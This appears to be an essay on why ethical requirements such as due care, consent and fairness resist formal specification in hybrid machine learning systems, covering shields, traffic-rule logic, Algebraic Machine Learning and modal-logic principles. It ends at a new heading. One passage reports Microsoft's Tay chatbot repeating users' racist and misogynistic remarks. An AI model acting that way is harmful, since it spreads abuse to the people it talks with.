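# Which ethical requirements resist formal specification in hybrid machine learning systems

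## Hybrid designs and what it takes to specify a requirement formally

A hybrid machine learning system combines rules that people write with behaviour that a model learns from data. In a self-driving car, for example, a neural network (a program whose numerical settings come from training on examples) turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions, while a written rule keeps the car below the speed limit. These systems have to meet ethical requirements, such as not hitting pedestrians or treating loan applicants fairly. Ethical requirements are things a system must do, avoid or respect for moral reasons, whether or not a law or standard also demands them. Engineers would like to put as many of them as possible into the written rules, because they can read, debate and check those rules. Some requirements are easy to write as rules, but others are hard, for various reasons.

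The effort grew out of machine ethics, the field that studies ethical reasoning by computers. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen gave the field its basic vocabulary in the late 2000s. In their top-down approach, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) summarises it, designers pick a moral theory and write algorithms that carry it out. In the bottom-up approach, the machine infers values from observed behaviour or feedback, without a full theory. Delphi, a large bottom-up system, was trained on 1.7 million annotations of everyday moral judgements, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Each approach is weak roughly where the other is strong, which is the basic case for combining them. Wallach and Allen thought of a hybrid as an agent that starts with a set of rules or values and then modifies them. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues still knew of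 no implemented hybrid ethical reasoner when they wrote *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017). The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) gives hybrids their own class, and Alcaraz had several working architectures to build on in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026).

### Where the rules sit

In a hybrid design, a rule component and a learned component both shape what the system does. The rule component holds the written rules and applies them, and the learned component comes from training. Designers have four usual places to put the rules.

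One hybrid design adds a filter, called a shield, that checks each action proposed by a learned policy (a mapping from situations to actions) and either lets it through or replaces it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that generates shields automatically from a logical specification, without needing to look inside the policy. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as minimally interfering because they override an action only when the system would otherwise be certain to violate the specification at some later point. Someone must also supply a model of the environment that gives at least an approximate account of which actions are unsafe in which states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* treats this as unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state of the world.

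Rules can also act earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and over many trials comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, added a rule component to this loop. Software translates the current state and the norms in force into a theory of deontic logic, the logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions. A theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from premises by fixed rules) then works out whether the action broke a norm, and the learning program is punished if it did. Neufeld treated avoiding violations as an objective separate from the main task, and found that the method worked whatever the size of the punishment. The AJAR system, which Alcaraz built earlier with colleagues, turns the verdict of a judging component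 into a number and combines it with the reward for the main task. With both methods, engineers have to retrain the system if they change the rules. They also have no guarantee of exactly what the system has learned, a criticism Alcaraz makes of training by penalties in general.

In other designs the network only outputs concepts, and written rules compute the answer from them. Zhang and Sheng (2024) describe one such system, by Marconato and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of 191 studies. The system extracts features from an image, a separate neural network turns them into concepts such as a colour, a shape or the identity of a handwritten digit, and explicit logical rules derive the result. In an addition task, the networks recognise the digits and the rules add them. Anyone can read the rules, but the step from pixels to "three" is encoded in the network's parameters and is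 hard to inspect.

The last option gives control to a reasoner that applies an ethical theory and queries a learned model when it needs a fact. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give the utilities of outcomes as an example of something a system might learn and then use top-down. Charisi and colleagues describe an architecture in which a software agent has a ranking of abstract principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". External components mark each possible action with the principles it would violate, and the agent selects the least unethical action according to the ranking. The ranking doesn't define harm, so the external components determine what counts as harm when they mark the actions. If a trained model does the marking, the design is a hybrid.

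A purely learned design has no rule component, so its conduct comes from training alone. Delphi is one example. Another is a language model that developers train on a list of principles in ordinary English, such as "be honest", although it can look like a hybrid because people wrote the principles. Human raters or another model interpret "be honest" during training, without exact rules of meaning, and the finished model retains only the resulting change in its numerical settings. Neufeld's agent is similar in that its rules can also be absent once training ends, but a theorem prover derived every punishment from a formal theory, and that theory remains available to test the agent against.

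### The parts of a formal specification

A formal specification is a statement, separate from the system and written in a language with exact rules of meaning, against which people can check the system's behaviour. In *Formal Specification*, an overview for software engineers, van Lamsweerde divides such a language into syntax (which strings of symbols count as sentences), semantics (what each sentence means in the domain) and proof theory (how to derive further information from the sentences). A contract in careful English can be precise without being formal in this sense.

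The vocabulary consists of predicates, symbols that are true or false of a situation, such as "pedestrian ahead". A predicate's grounding is its link to the things in the world it is meant to pick out. Van Lamsweerde holds that this link must be precise but informal, because formally defining every term would require further terms, which would need definitions of their own.

In model checking, engineers build a model M of the system, and software checks whether a formula φ holds in every possible execution of M. Dennis and Fisher write this as M ⊨ φ. A monitor checks the formula only on a single run, as it happens.

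### From the speed limit to due care

Take the rule "never exceed the posted limit". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, worked out a procedure for German traffic law. Split the rule into a premise, which covers when it applies, and a conclusion, which covers what the driver must then do. Collect the exceptions and write their negations into the premise. Then break everything down into predicates. The result has the form

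□(premise → conclusion)

in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of situations, where □ means "at every moment". The speed rule applies always, so it needs no premise and shrinks to

□ ¬over_limit(car)

Here ¬ means "not", and over_limit(car) is true whenever the car's speed exceeds the limit for its lane. *TR2MTL* (2024), a framework that uses a language model for the translation, produces a formula of the same shape but writes the operator as G, for "globally".

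The formula has an exact meaning. It is true of a run of the car, which is a series of moments, if over_limit is false at every moment. With a limit of 50 km/h, a log of 47, 49 and 50 passes. A log of 47, 51 and 49 fails at the second entry, and later speeds cannot change that result. Esterle and colleagues call over_limit trivial to calculate, though they assume that the car has the limit available. A sign hidden behind a branch is a problem of grounding, not a defect in the formula.

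Many traffic rules are more complicated. A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion holds unless a stronger reason or an exception overrides it. For example, the German ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic or on acceleration lanes, among other cases, and each exception makes the rule's premise longer. A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when someone has broken another obligation. For example, a driver who violates the duty not to hit a parked car must then stop.

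The requirement to "drive with due care" already has a legal definition in Britain. Under the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person drives without due care "if (and only if)" the driving "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". It is easy to write this requirement as □ ¬below_standard(car), but someone must then state when below_standard is true in terms that a program can evaluate. Speed, distance and lane position are not enough, because forty kilometres an hour may be careful on an empty street but careless outside a school at closing time. Under the Act, a court must also consider the circumstances that the driver could be expected to be aware of, plus any that the driver actually knew about, so two identical manoeuvres can lead to different verdicts. The standard also depends on who is driving. Police drivers who have had prescribed training and are driving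 for police purposes are compared with a competent and careful constable who has had the same training. Attempts to define the predicate keep relying on the word "careful", which the formula was supposed to replace.

Much the same standard will probably apply to machines. In June 2026 the British government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on draft principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles to allow on public roads. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the benchmark as safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The draft groups the behaviour of such drivers under five themes: how they handle the vehicle, how they anticipate, notice and respond to hazards, whether they follow traffic rules, how they interact with other road users, and how they adapt to road conditions. Following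 traffic rules is only one of the five, so a car that satisfied a perfect formalisation of the traffic code would still have to be assessed on the other four.

Part of the difficulty is open texture, which means that a term is clear in ordinary cases but leaves unforeseen ones undecided. Reading a newspaper at the wheel is clearly careless, but nobody in 1988 had in mind the question of whether a driverless car is careless when it stops dead for a drifting plastic bag.

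### Three ways to resist

Even when people can write a requirement formally, the formal statement may differ from what the requirement demands. This difference is called the specification gap. Dennis and Fisher report an example from a smart-home controller that applied the principle of double effect, under which, among other conditions, a bad effect must not be the means to a good one. In the scenario, a fire broke out after dark. The designers had given people's safety a value of 10 and lights being on a value of −1, because lights use resources, and they expected the controller to switch on the lights and evacuate the house. But people need light to find the way out, so the lights were a means to the rescue. Because the lights had a negative value, the controller rejected the plan and did not evacuate the house, even though the plan's total value was +9.

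Someone can find and repair a mistake like that, so it does not necessarily mean that the requirement resists specification. In this case, the developers could not agree on the repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a side effect of the lights, which would remove it from the causal chain. A requirement resists specification when the gap remains after competent people have done their best, which can happen in three different ways.

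Whether any formula can express a requirement depends on the specification language and its vocabulary. Van Lamsweerde points out that state-based languages cannot refer to the past, so engineers have to add auxiliary variables to record whether an event has occurred, and that one relatively simple requirement about the order of events takes six levels of nested operators in linear temporal logic. Those problems have workarounds. Vocabulary matters because anyone can introduce a predicate called due_care and claim to have formalised the requirement, so the existence of a formula is meaningful only if people can determine whether its predicates are true without first making the moral judgement.

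Sometimes several formulas express a requirement about equally well, with no clear basis for choosing among them. Esterle and colleagues faced this problem repeatedly. They found no definition of "dense" traffic that a vehicle could use, so they counted traffic as dense around any car with at least eight others within 20 metres. A somewhat different number or radius would have been just as faithful to the text. For the rule that an overtaking driver must travel at a "substantially higher" speed, they used a difference of 10 km/h, which German judges had set for trucks, because they had no figure for passenger cars. The number of violations found depends partly on such choices. In recorded German traffic, drivers failed to keep a safe distance about 8% of the time by the group's formula, and the group found many more violations than an earlier study of the same rule. They attribute the difference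 to including the driver's reaction time.

Finally, the right formula may exist but be impossible to apply. A rule about safe distance needs the maximum braking of the vehicles involved, which can change with the road surface, and a car may be unable to measure that in advance. Predicates that rely on a trained model raise a similar problem. Charisi and colleagues also note that the more expressive a formal language is, the more computation it takes to work out what follows from statements in it, so a formula detailed enough to be right may take too long to evaluate when a car has to brake immediately.

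Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A richer formal language can express some requirements that a poorer one cannot, but it cannot settle an arbitrary threshold, which a court, regulator or standards body has to decide. Better sensors and faster hardware help only where the formula is already right. Due care has all three problems: nobody has reduced the whole of it to neutral predicates, the parts that people have formalised have competing versions, and some of those parts depend on facts that a car cannot observe.

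## Two attempts to build ethical requirements into hybrid systems

Researchers have tried to build ethical requirements into hybrid designs from different starting points. Fox and Fortes Rey (2024), in *Representing Human Ethical Requirements in Hybrid Machine Learning Models*, took requirements that institutions had already written into traffic regulations and medical procedures, and represented both in one learning method. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, started from moral philosophy, wrote three general principles in logical notation and relied on data for the facts. Neither paper reports how a finished system behaved, but both give enough detail to show which parts of the design are formal and which depend on data or human judgement.

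### Rules and examples in one algebra

Fox and Fortes Rey used Algebraic Machine Learning, which Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja introduced in *Algebraic Machine Learning* (2018). The method builds an algebra (a set of symbols with an operation for combining them) in which the relations people have stated are true, rather than adjusting numerical settings as neural network training does.

The basic symbols, called constants, stand for things like "pixel 3 is black" or "there is fog". An operation written ⊙ merges constants into terms. Order and repetition don't matter, so a term behaves like a set. For example, a picture is the merge of its pixels, and a traffic situation is the merge of everything recorded about it. The relation a ≤ b means that b contains a, or a ⊙ b = b.

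Engineers state the task as a list, called an embedding, of relations that must hold and relations that must not. A picture labelled "dog" contributes the relation dog ≤ picture and the denial truck ≰ picture. Background knowledge has the same form. For instance, to convey that brightness is a number, engineers add a chain of relations in which each level's constant contains the previous level's. *Semantic Embeddings in Semilattices*, a 2022 paper on how to write such lists, describes an embedding as "only a problem statement", because training still has to find a structure that satisfies it.

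That structure consists of atoms, each of which is a list of constants. An atom is present in a situation if at least one of its constants is. The relation a ≤ b holds exactly when every atom present in a is also present in b. *Algebraic Machine Learning* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a class of 4 × 4 black-and-white images in which only the first column is entirely black. After the algorithm had processed all 3,375 such images, 51 atoms remained. Four atoms each link the class to a different black pixel in the first column, so an image belongs to the class only if all four pixels are black. Another three each link the class to the four white pixels of another column, so each of those columns must contain at least one white pixel. The other 44 express trivial facts, such as that a pixel is either black or white. People can read the rule off the atoms,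 although nobody had given it to the algorithm.

The same mechanism also protects rules that people write. To make a ≤ b true, the algorithm finds the atoms in a that are missing from b and replaces each with wider atoms that also include constants from b's atoms. Every atom of a is then present in b. Relations enforced earlier stay true as new ones are added. The practical version of the algorithm discards most atoms to save computation. This cannot make a required relation false, but it could make a forbidden one true, so the algorithm tracks an extra quantity to prevent that. Fox and Fortes Rey are referring to this check when they write that the core algorithms maintain human-defined constraints as training generates new atoms.

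Algebraic Machine Learning doesn't quite fit any of the four places for rules described earlier, because its atoms express the written rules and the learned patterns together. The embedding still works as a formal specification because software can test the trained atoms against it.

Suppose engineers wrote the rule unsafe ≤ red_light ⊙ crosses_line. The guarantee would then apply to every situation that contains both constants, so each would also contain "unsafe". Adding more constants never removes a conclusion, so a car that a police officer waves through a red light would still be classed as unsafe, unless the engineers had built that exception into their constants.

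Results are less certain for cases that no written rule settles. Martin-Maroto and colleagues trained the method on 50,000 handwritten digits and found that only about 70% of the test images met the exact condition for some digit. For the others, they took the digit with the fewest missing atoms as a best guess, and overall accuracy was 97.63%. In *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines*, Méndez, Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja (2026) got their main results by training a simple statistical classifier on top of the atoms. With 50 to 2,000 training examples, this combination beat neural networks and other standard methods overall on twelve image datasets, though XGBoost did best on 29 datasets of tables. However, the algebra's guarantee need not extend to the system's final answer, because a statistical layer gives the atoms its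 own weights and could in principle return "safe" for a situation in which the algebra contains "unsafe".

### Red lights and ways of walking

Fox and Fortes Rey chose one case they call locally simple and one they call locally complex. "Local" refers to where and when a person meets the requirement. Stopping at a red light is locally simple because the requirement is clear and leaves little room for interpretation. Diagnosing functional disorders, which are illnesses whose symptoms doctors cannot fully explain, is locally complex because the requirements are less well defined and people interpret them differently.

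In the traffic case, some constants stand for fixed things, such as coordinates, road crossings and traffic lights, and others for changing conditions, such as road works, fog and snow. The output is either "safe driving", which follows the regulations, or "unsafe driving", which violates them. The system only makes predictions about human drivers. For example, Fox and Fortes Rey mention predicting whether an accident will happen on each city block in the next 15 minutes. The duty to stop at a red light therefore enters the model as part of the definition of a label. It doesn't limit what the system itself may do, as a shield or a penalty during training is meant to do.

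The medical case is linked more indirectly to its ideal, universal healthcare. When demand exceeds supply, doctors have to decide who needs care most, which requires good diagnoses. Functional disorders often go undiagnosed for a long time or are misdiagnosed. Depression and related conditions can worsen or prolong them, and depression can show in how a person walks. The system therefore receives ten gait measurements from an existing dataset. The only domain knowledge that Fox and Fortes Rey added was that each measurement is a number. This does not address who should be treated first, how bad a wrong diagnosis is or what a doctor owes a patient.

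People formalised little in either case. They fixed the vocabulary and the output categories, and for gait they added the ordering of numbers. The systems learned the link between circumstances and outcomes from data. People still chose the features, determined the content of the regulations and decided how to use the output. They also kept part of the upkeep. Fox and Fortes Rey suggest that a system could collect new speed limits automatically, but that a person would have to define how a change in employment law affects delivery drivers. The method itself can take much more formal content than this. Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja encoded a chessboard and the rules by which queens attack, and the algebra found complete placements of non-attacking queens without any examples. However, that task didn't require anyone to interpret its terms, because what counts as a square on a chessboard is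 already clear.

Fox and Fortes Rey explain the contrast between their cases with a chain that runs from vague to precise. It starts with a broad ethical ideal and passes through public debate about social choices, then legislation, regulations, observational data and implementation requirements, before reaching the implementation. Engineers work at the end of this chain, so by the time they encode a red light, legislators and road authorities have already translated the sanctity of life into a signal with one agreed meaning. For functional disorders, the chain also reaches laws and hospital procedures, but doctors cannot yet explain the disorders well enough to define them precisely.

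The distinction works better for single requirements than for whole fields. Traffic law also contains less simple concepts, such as due care and "dense" traffic, and even people who encode the same plain rule can disagree about it. Fox and Fortes Rey point out that locally simple rules can be part of wider ethical complexity. A speed limit may change overnight, so that a driver is fined for a speed that was legal on the same road for years. Delivery companies may set schedules that push self-employed drivers to speed, while only the drivers pay the fines. A formula for the speed limit could classify all these cases correctly without establishing whether the penalty is fair.

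Fox and Fortes Rey mainly conclude that the limits on representing ethical requirements hold "irrespective of what type of machine learning is used". They give two reasons: complex requirements are hard to define, and people can interpret the same implementation in opposing ways, as when a patient rejects a diagnosis. Both problems arise outside the learning step, so a different learning method plausibly would not remove them. But they argue for this conclusion without testing it experimentally. The study consists of two illustrations using one method. Fox and Fortes Rey created no new data and report no accuracy score, though they explain how to calculate one. They also state that comparing types of hybrid machine learning is not their purpose. So an engineer can't learn from the study whether another method, such as a shield, would have captured more of either requirement.

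The wider project doesn't supply the missing evidence. The European Union funded the study through a project called ALMA, whose aims included respecting "hard" human-defined constraints and integrating complex ethical ones. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's public summary up to August 2023, lists medical image classification, robotic ironing and garment folding, and a tool for exploring music through gestures as use cases. It doesn't describe any of them as a test of an ethical constraint.

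### Principles in modal logic

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson wanted ethical principles to do all of the moral work in a hybrid design and learning to do none of it. Their design evaluates action plans, each of which consists of an agent's reasons and the action that those reasons are supposed to justify:

C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

The arrow means that agent a regards conditions C as justifying action A, so it is not ordinary implication. For an autonomous vehicle, Kim and colleagues treat the software's designer as the agent.

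A plan must satisfy three principles. The generalization principle requires the agent's reasons to be consistent with the assumption that everyone who has those reasons acts the same way. The utility principle requires the plan to produce at least as much total expected welfare as any other available ethical plan. The autonomy principle forbids plans that conflict with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. Applying a principle to a plan yields a test proposition that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Researchers or a trained model then check whether it is true.

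Kim and colleagues write the generalization principle in quantified modal logic, which adds operators for possibility and similar notions to the ordinary logic of "all" and "some":

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The part beginning with ∀x means that everyone adopts the plan. C(a) ∧ A(a) means that the agent's reasons still apply and the agent still acts on them. P means that all of this is physically possible at once, and ◇ₐ means that the agent can rationally believe that it is.

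In one of their examples, the designer of a self-driving ambulance programs it to use its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner. C(a) is then "the ambulance can arrive sooner by using siren and lights", and A(a) is "it will use them". Substituting these into the formula gives the test proposition that the designer can rationally believe sirens and lights would still save time if all ambulances used them on all trips, emergency or not. If research shows that most drivers would start to ignore sirens, C(a) would stop being true once every ambulance followed the plan, which is evidence that the test proposition is false and the plan unethical.

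With the added condition that the ambulance uses its siren only when a patient is in danger, the plan would probably pass, because drivers would have a reason to keep making way. The verdict depends heavily on which reasons go into C. Kim and colleagues ask for the most general set of conditions that the agent takes as justifying the action, which stops people from rescuing a bad plan by adding irrelevant details. But someone still has to establish what the agent's reasons are, and for a machine that means asking its designers.

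Another example shows how much the result can depend on a single operator, P. A pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. If the driver brakes, the second car may crash into the first. If the driver doesn't brake, the pedestrian will die or suffer serious injury. Braking passes the autonomy test because it is possible that the second car will stop in time, "even if this is improbable". Failing to brake does not pass, so the driver should brake. Most people would probably agree, but the formula would give the same answer if the chance of avoiding a rear collision were one in a thousand and the vehicle behind were a full minibus, because P covers anything possible, however unlikely. The utility principle considers expected outcomes, but Kim and colleagues see no need to apply it when only one option has passed the autonomy test. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker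 (2019) add in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, an earlier version of the argument, that the answer in this case depends on physics, so there is little point in surveying drivers about it.

These formulas don't meet the definition of a formal specification. Kim and colleagues state that they propose no formal semantics and use logical notation only to make their principles more precise. Without exact rules for when "can rationally believe" or "regards as justifying" is true, a model checker can't evaluate the formulas. Kim and colleagues have formalised the structure of a moral argument. Facts such as how shop owners would respond to widespread theft, or drivers to constant sirens, come from data, while people supply the principles, the action plans and the reasons in each plan. Kim and colleagues expect that software could generate the test propositions fairly easily,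 though less easily for the utility principle. They leave the engineering to others.

The design is also better at rejecting plans than at approving them. A plan that fails any of the three tests is unethical by Kim and colleagues' account, because each principle states a necessary condition. But they do not claim that the principles are exhaustive, so a plan that passes all three may still be wrong for another reason.

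### Does the design avoid deriving "ought" from "is"?

The reason for keeping principles and data apart is that premises that only describe the world cannot validly support a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, "few people are honest" does not imply that dishonesty is ethical. Kim and colleagues think that designers make this mistake when they teach machines ethics by having them imitate people. Their standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. They contrast it with a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing considerate pedestrians. The same wheelchair, trained on a crowded New York street, might have learned to jostle people. It behaved well because of whom the researchers chose for it to observe, and that choice was an ethical decision.

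In their view, training on the judgements of professional ethicists does not solve the problem, because developers would need independent principles to tell whether the ethicists were right. Studies have also found ethicists' intuitions to be as vulnerable to bias as other people's.

A defender of learned values can add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Combined with facts about what people value, this premise validly yields conclusions about what machines ought to do. Kim and colleagues accept that the inference is valid, but they object to the premise. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) calls it self-defeating, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in one another. The 2021 paper adds that the same problem arises again when someone has to justify the premise.

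These are good objections to the premise, but the inference is valid whether or not the premise is true. The generalization principle is also a moral premise that needs justification. Kim and colleagues base it on the idea that if certain reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. They say they will not try to defend their chosen principles in the paper. Their design avoids deriving "ought" from "is", but any design with an explicit moral premise can do the same, with or without modal logic. Fox and Fortes Rey's traffic model has such a premise in its labels. Because "unsafe" means "violates the regulations", a driver who runs a red light counts as unsafe even if thousands of others in the training data did the same.

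The point about logic applies to arguments, and training a model is not an argument. A system that imitates decent people may well behave decently, but the fact that people behave that way does not make its behaviour right. Kim and colleagues concede that learning from experience doesn't automatically involve the fallacy, particularly when ethical principles validate the norms the machine has learned.

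Their claim that observation settles only factual questions is harder to defend. A test proposition is about what an agent can rationally believe, but a survey records what people actually believe. The 2018 paper proposes polling people on whether a thief could get away with taking unguarded goods if everyone did so. It acknowledges that popular opinion can be irrational but accepts it as a first approximation. To improve on that approximation, someone has to apply a standard of good reasoning, which is a norm for beliefs rather than actions. Utility raises a similar problem, because Kim and colleagues use people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them. The 2019 paper warns that preferences can come from prejudice, so someone has to decide which ones to count.

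This matters little in the ambulance example, because whether drivers would ignore constant sirens is close to an ordinary factual question. It matters more in another of the 2018 paper's examples, where a driver pulls out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. In some countries drivers expect this and make room. The paper suggests that people on the main road there perhaps give implied consent simply by driving on it, in which case the manoeuvre respects their autonomy. A survey could establish that the custom exists and that most drivers know about it. But whether going along with a custom amounts to consent is a moral question, and the test proposition cannot be evaluated without an answer to it.

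## Terms whose boundaries are not settled

Ethical requirements often use the word "consent". A signed form clearly counts as consent and a refusal clearly does not. Competent speakers who know all the facts may still disagree about cases in between, such as a driver who goes along with a local custom. "Harm", "safe", "cruel" and "fair" have similar borderline cases. The predicates of a formal specification allow no undecided cases, so its writers have to decide cases that the requirement left open.

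### Four kinds of unsettled term

A term is vague if it has no sharp cut-off. For example, a delivery robot might be required to slow down on crowded pavements. Forty people on a short stretch of pavement are a crowd and two are not, but if people leave one at a time, no single departure makes the pavement uncrowded. The robot's program needs a number, which the meaning of "crowded" doesn't supply. Esterle and colleagues had the same difficulty with "dense" traffic.

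Open texture is harder to see, because a term can have it and still be clear in every case anyone has met. According to *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 and described it as something like the "possibility of vagueness". One of his examples was an animal that looks like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. Nobody has had to decide whether such an animal would still be a cat. Waismann thought more accurate rules could fix vagueness but not open texture, because people cannot rule out every kind of surprise in advance.

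In the early twentieth century, doctors could take "dead" to mean that heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. Mechanical ventilators later kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a new criterion based on the brain. If someone in 1940 had formalised the requirement "never remove the heart of a living patient", with "living" defined as "has a heartbeat", the formula would have matched doctors' judgement for years, but it would forbid the transplants surgeons now perform with hearts from brain-dead donors.

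The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park, first appeared in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller and has become a centrepiece of legal theory, as *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) notes. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule covers a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that lawmakers leave such questions open because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to foresee. When the toy car turns up, someone has to weigh quiet in the park against the children's fun. Fuller replied with the example of an army truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but banning it seems to miss the purpose of the rule.

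Thornton argues that Hart and Waismann were writing about different things. Waismann's open texture is a property of concepts, as the original German phrase, *Porosität der Begriffe* ("porosity of concepts"), shows. Hart's belongs to legal rules and is closer to what lawyers ordinarily call vagueness. The difference matters for specification because defining a rule's words precisely can still leave its application in dispute. If a city replaced "vehicle" with "motorised object over 200 kilograms", the memorial truck would meet the definition, but people would still disagree about whether the rule should apply to it.

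Thick concepts, a term from the philosopher Bernard Williams, both describe and evaluate. "Cruel" is a standard example. A robot in a care home might be required not to treat residents cruelly, and engineers could list hitting, shouting and withholding food. However, withholding food before an operation isn't cruel, whereas telling a widow with dementia every morning that her husband is dead may be, even if it is true and the robot says it gently. John McDowell argued in 1981 that someone who did not grasp the evaluation behind such a word might be unable to apply it to new cases, because the acts it covers need not have anything else in common. R. M. Hare thought that the descriptive part of a word's meaning could be separated from the attitude it expresses. If Hare was right, engineers could formalise the description and leave out the attitude, but they would first have to find a description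 that includes the widow's case and excludes the surgical patient's.

In 1956, W. B. Gallie described essentially contested concepts, such as justice, democracy and art. Li (2026) writes in *Metis AI* that people dispute the correct application of these concepts permanently and legitimately. For example, two editors may disagree about the requirement that an automated news feed must support democratic debate. One thinks the feed should follow what most voters care about, and the other thinks small parties should get as much space as large ones. Even if they agree on every fact about the feed, a more precise threshold won't settle the dispute, because each thinks the other is measuring the wrong thing. "Fair" has the same problem, and researchers have given it several competing formal definitions.

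A term's boundaries can be unsettled in more than one way. "Harm" is vague at its lower edge because it is unclear whether a scratch counts. It is also open-textured, since few people have had to consider whether deleting a chatbot modelled on a dead relative harms the family.

### From an unsettled term to a ruling

The argument that these requirements resist formal specification runs as follows:

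1. The requirement contains a term whose application is unsettled in some possible cases.
2. A formal predicate has a fixed extension, which means that the set of situations it is true of is settled in advance.
3. Any fixed extension gives an answer in cases that the requirement leaves open.
4. The formula therefore decides something that the requirement does not, so it is a ruling about the requirement and not a translation of it.

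Some philosophers deny that vague words have unsettled boundaries. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know. On this view, a given pavement becomes crowded at an exact number of people, and a formula could happen to use that number. The formula would then be a correct translation, but the engineers could never know that, so they would still have to pick a number without being able to justify choosing it over its neighbours.

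Engineers have more to gain from questioning whether a term needs a fixed set of cases to which it applies. Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1, so a pavement with fifteen people on it might be crowded to degree 0.6. But someone has to choose the curve that turns fifteen people into 0.6 and the degree at which the robot slows down. Adding a third value, "undecided", has a similar drawback, because the undecided cases also need boundaries.

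Another option is to leave the predicate undefined. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate parts of an Australian consumer protection code for telephone companies into logical rules. They instructed the models to split "urgent complaint" into two simple predicates, complaint(X) and urgent(X). They then checked the output with six questions, such as whether it covered the whole text and whether it confused permissions with obligations. None of the questions covers when urgent(X) is true. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to speed up the translation, since an experienced coder reportedly manages only four or five pages a day. But a program cannot apply the rule until a person or a trained model decides which complaints are urgent. If a person decides case by case, nobody has to make a ruling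 in advance, but software can no longer check compliance by itself.

The claim that a fixed extension settles open cases also matters less if such cases never come up. Engineers can often deal with vagueness by restricting where a system operates, because they know roughly which cases to keep out. For example, a robot that works only in a warehouse aisle closed to people will not encounter a borderline crowd. This approach is less help with open texture, because engineers don't know which cases to exclude when nobody has thought of the troublesome ones.

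Even if every step of the argument is sound, it supports only a modest conclusion. A ruling on where a term's boundary lies can be harmless, as when a robot's designers count a pavement as crowded at twelve people but not at eleven. The argument doesn't support Li's stronger claims that formalising certain kinds of practical knowledge destroys it, and that contested concepts resist precise definition "by their nature". After Esterle and colleagues had defined dense traffic, people could still object that eight nearby cars was too high a threshold, because they could compare the definition with what they ordinarily meant by the term.

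### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programmers often make these rulings unintentionally. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, points out that the machine cannot reason about law, so the programmer must make the program follow the law's letter and intent. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how much programmers' choices could vary, using a law that appears to need no interpretation.

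Researchers recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute and paired the record with the speed limits along the way. Fifty-two programmers, working separately, then each wrote a program to detect violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law", while others worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. The Uehiro Centre's commentary on the experiment, *Strict-ish liability?*, reports that the number of tickets for the same journey ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

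The speed and the limit were both exact numbers. Even so, all 52 programs could have agreed with the formula □ ¬over_limit(car) and still have issued different numbers of tickets, because the formula determines whether the driver ever broke the limit but not how many offences that amounts to. If a car stays above the limit for a minute and the sensor takes sixty readings, that could count as one offence or sixty. The question doesn't arise for a police officer with a speed gun, who takes only one reading. The programmers also had to decide whether a longer violation was worse and whether to tolerate small excesses. One reason to tolerate them is that hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly at it.

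Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

The experiment shows that enforcing an exact speed limit requires decisions that the limit doesn't specify. People usually make those decisions as they enforce the law, but Hartzog told Ars Technica that with automated enforcement they must all be made in advance. The range from none to one per reading, however, is a poor measure of how unsettled speeding law is. The groups had different instructions, which must account for some of the spread, and the students had no legal training. A range also reports only the two extremes, so a couple of unusual programs could have produced it.

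### Three coders and the Copyright Act

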